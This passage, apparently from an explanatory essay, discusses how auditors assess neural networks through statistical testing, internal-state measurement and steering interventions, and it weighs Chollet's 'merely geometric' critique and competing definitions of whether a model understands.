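An auditor who can only send prompts to a model has to reason statistically. Suppose the model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. A model that failed once in 1,000 cases would pass all 3,000 less than 5% of the time, so this model's failure rate is probably lower. But this applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. The cipher results suggest that adding rare versions of common tasks, and cases where the right answer looks unlikely, would be an easy way to improve the tests.

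An auditor with access to the model's internal states can also check whether it reaches its answers by a procedure that should work in other situations. The transformer trained on shortest routes through Manhattan shows why this is useful. Nearly every turn it suggested was legal, but it failed badly when detours forced it off its usual paths.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is a poor substitute for measuring its internal states. Gyges points out that a model may generate an explanation that it added two numbers by carrying digits, as taught in school, when measurements show a different process. The explanation is itself generated text, and carrying digits is a very common explanation of addition in written text.

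Developers mostly control models by statistical means. They change the training data, the rewards or the prompt to make some responses more probable. They can do this without knowing the procedure the model uses, but then they can't be sure how training has changed that procedure. A model that stops giving a wrong answer may have corrected a misconception or merely learned to avoid a phrase.

Interventions target a particular state. Gyges gives the example of "Golden Gate Claude". Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude that was active when the text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers held this feature at a high value, Claude brought up the bridge even when it made no sense to. This is strong evidence that the feature affects the output, but it also shows how blunt such control can be. Steering along a curve can be more precise, but the results in language models are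 mixed.

Unfamiliar inputs are the hardest case for either description. The statistical description helps predict failures, because a model is less reliable where little of its training text is relevant. But a prompt's rarity is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Most sums of two six-digit numbers have probably never appeared in any text, yet a model that has learned to add can still handle them.

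Researchers who know the procedure can work out which differences between inputs matter to it. In the line-break example, a long word changes only the count, while "@@" can disrupt the counting itself. This knowledge is useful only while the model keeps using that procedure. Othello-GPT seems to combine several methods, and an unusual input could make it rely on one that nobody has examined instead of one that is well understood.

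Some researchers use measures of shape to estimate a network's reliability without identifying a procedure. Corneanu and colleagues built a graph of which units in an image network tend to be active together and measured its holes. According to Rabiza, this let them predict test accuracy with errors between 4.6% and 8.45%, without using any test images. Such an estimate could be useful when labelled images are scarce. But the method estimates accuracy on an ordinary test set, and the evidence is a correlation across networks, so it is a weak basis for predicting how a network will perform on a new kind of image.

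### "Merely" geometric

The geometric description often comes from people who are impressed by neural networks, but critics have used it too. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, wrote in 2017 that a deep learning model is just a chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations. He compared training to finding a way to uncrumple two sheets of paper that have been crumpled together into a ball.

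Chollet emphasized how little such a chain can do. He argued that a network can learn a task only if a continuous transformation leads from the inputs to the outputs and the training examples cover the inputs densely. He thought most computer programs couldn't be expressed as continuous transformations, and said that sorting a list, for example, was very difficult for networks to learn.

Continuity limits what a network can compute, as the disc inside the ring shows for narrow networks, but it rules out less than one might expect. A network can do exact modular addition using rotation, which is continuous. A language model also runs its layers again for every new token, and a tiny change in the scores can change which token the program selects. Because this selection isn't continuous, a limit on what one pass can compute doesn't necessarily limit a long series of passes.

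The condition about dense examples is harder to dismiss. The addition network was trained on 30% of all possible pairs, which is dense. Othello-GPT handled games from an opening missing from its training data, but those games followed the same rules on the same board. How far a network can generalize beyond its examples depends on the procedure it has learned, which the word "geometric" doesn't specify.

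Calling a network "merely geometric" is therefore, on its own, no better an argument than calling it "merely statistical", and someone who uses either description can commit the Redescription Fallacy. Ren and Lim avoided it by proving that narrow ReLU networks can't separate linked rings. No comparable proof covers reasoning or language use in large transformers, which have thousands of dimensions and can read their own output.

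### Whether a model understands

Keyon Vafa, whose experiments include the Manhattan routes and the planetary orbits, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that researchers are still working out what it would mean for a system to understand something, and that there is "definitely no consensus".

Some definitions of understanding require certain abilities, such as answering new questions and explaining the answers. Careful testing can provide evidence of these abilities, whatever procedure the model uses. Other definitions require an internal model of the subject, so findings such as Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board are relevant. The same network can meet one kind of definition better than the other. For example, the transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan does fairly well by a definition based on ability but badly by one that requires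 an accurate map.

Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of communicative intent, so neither result would meet their definition. Measurements can show what a network does and what it uses to do it, but they can't determine which of these definitions to choose.
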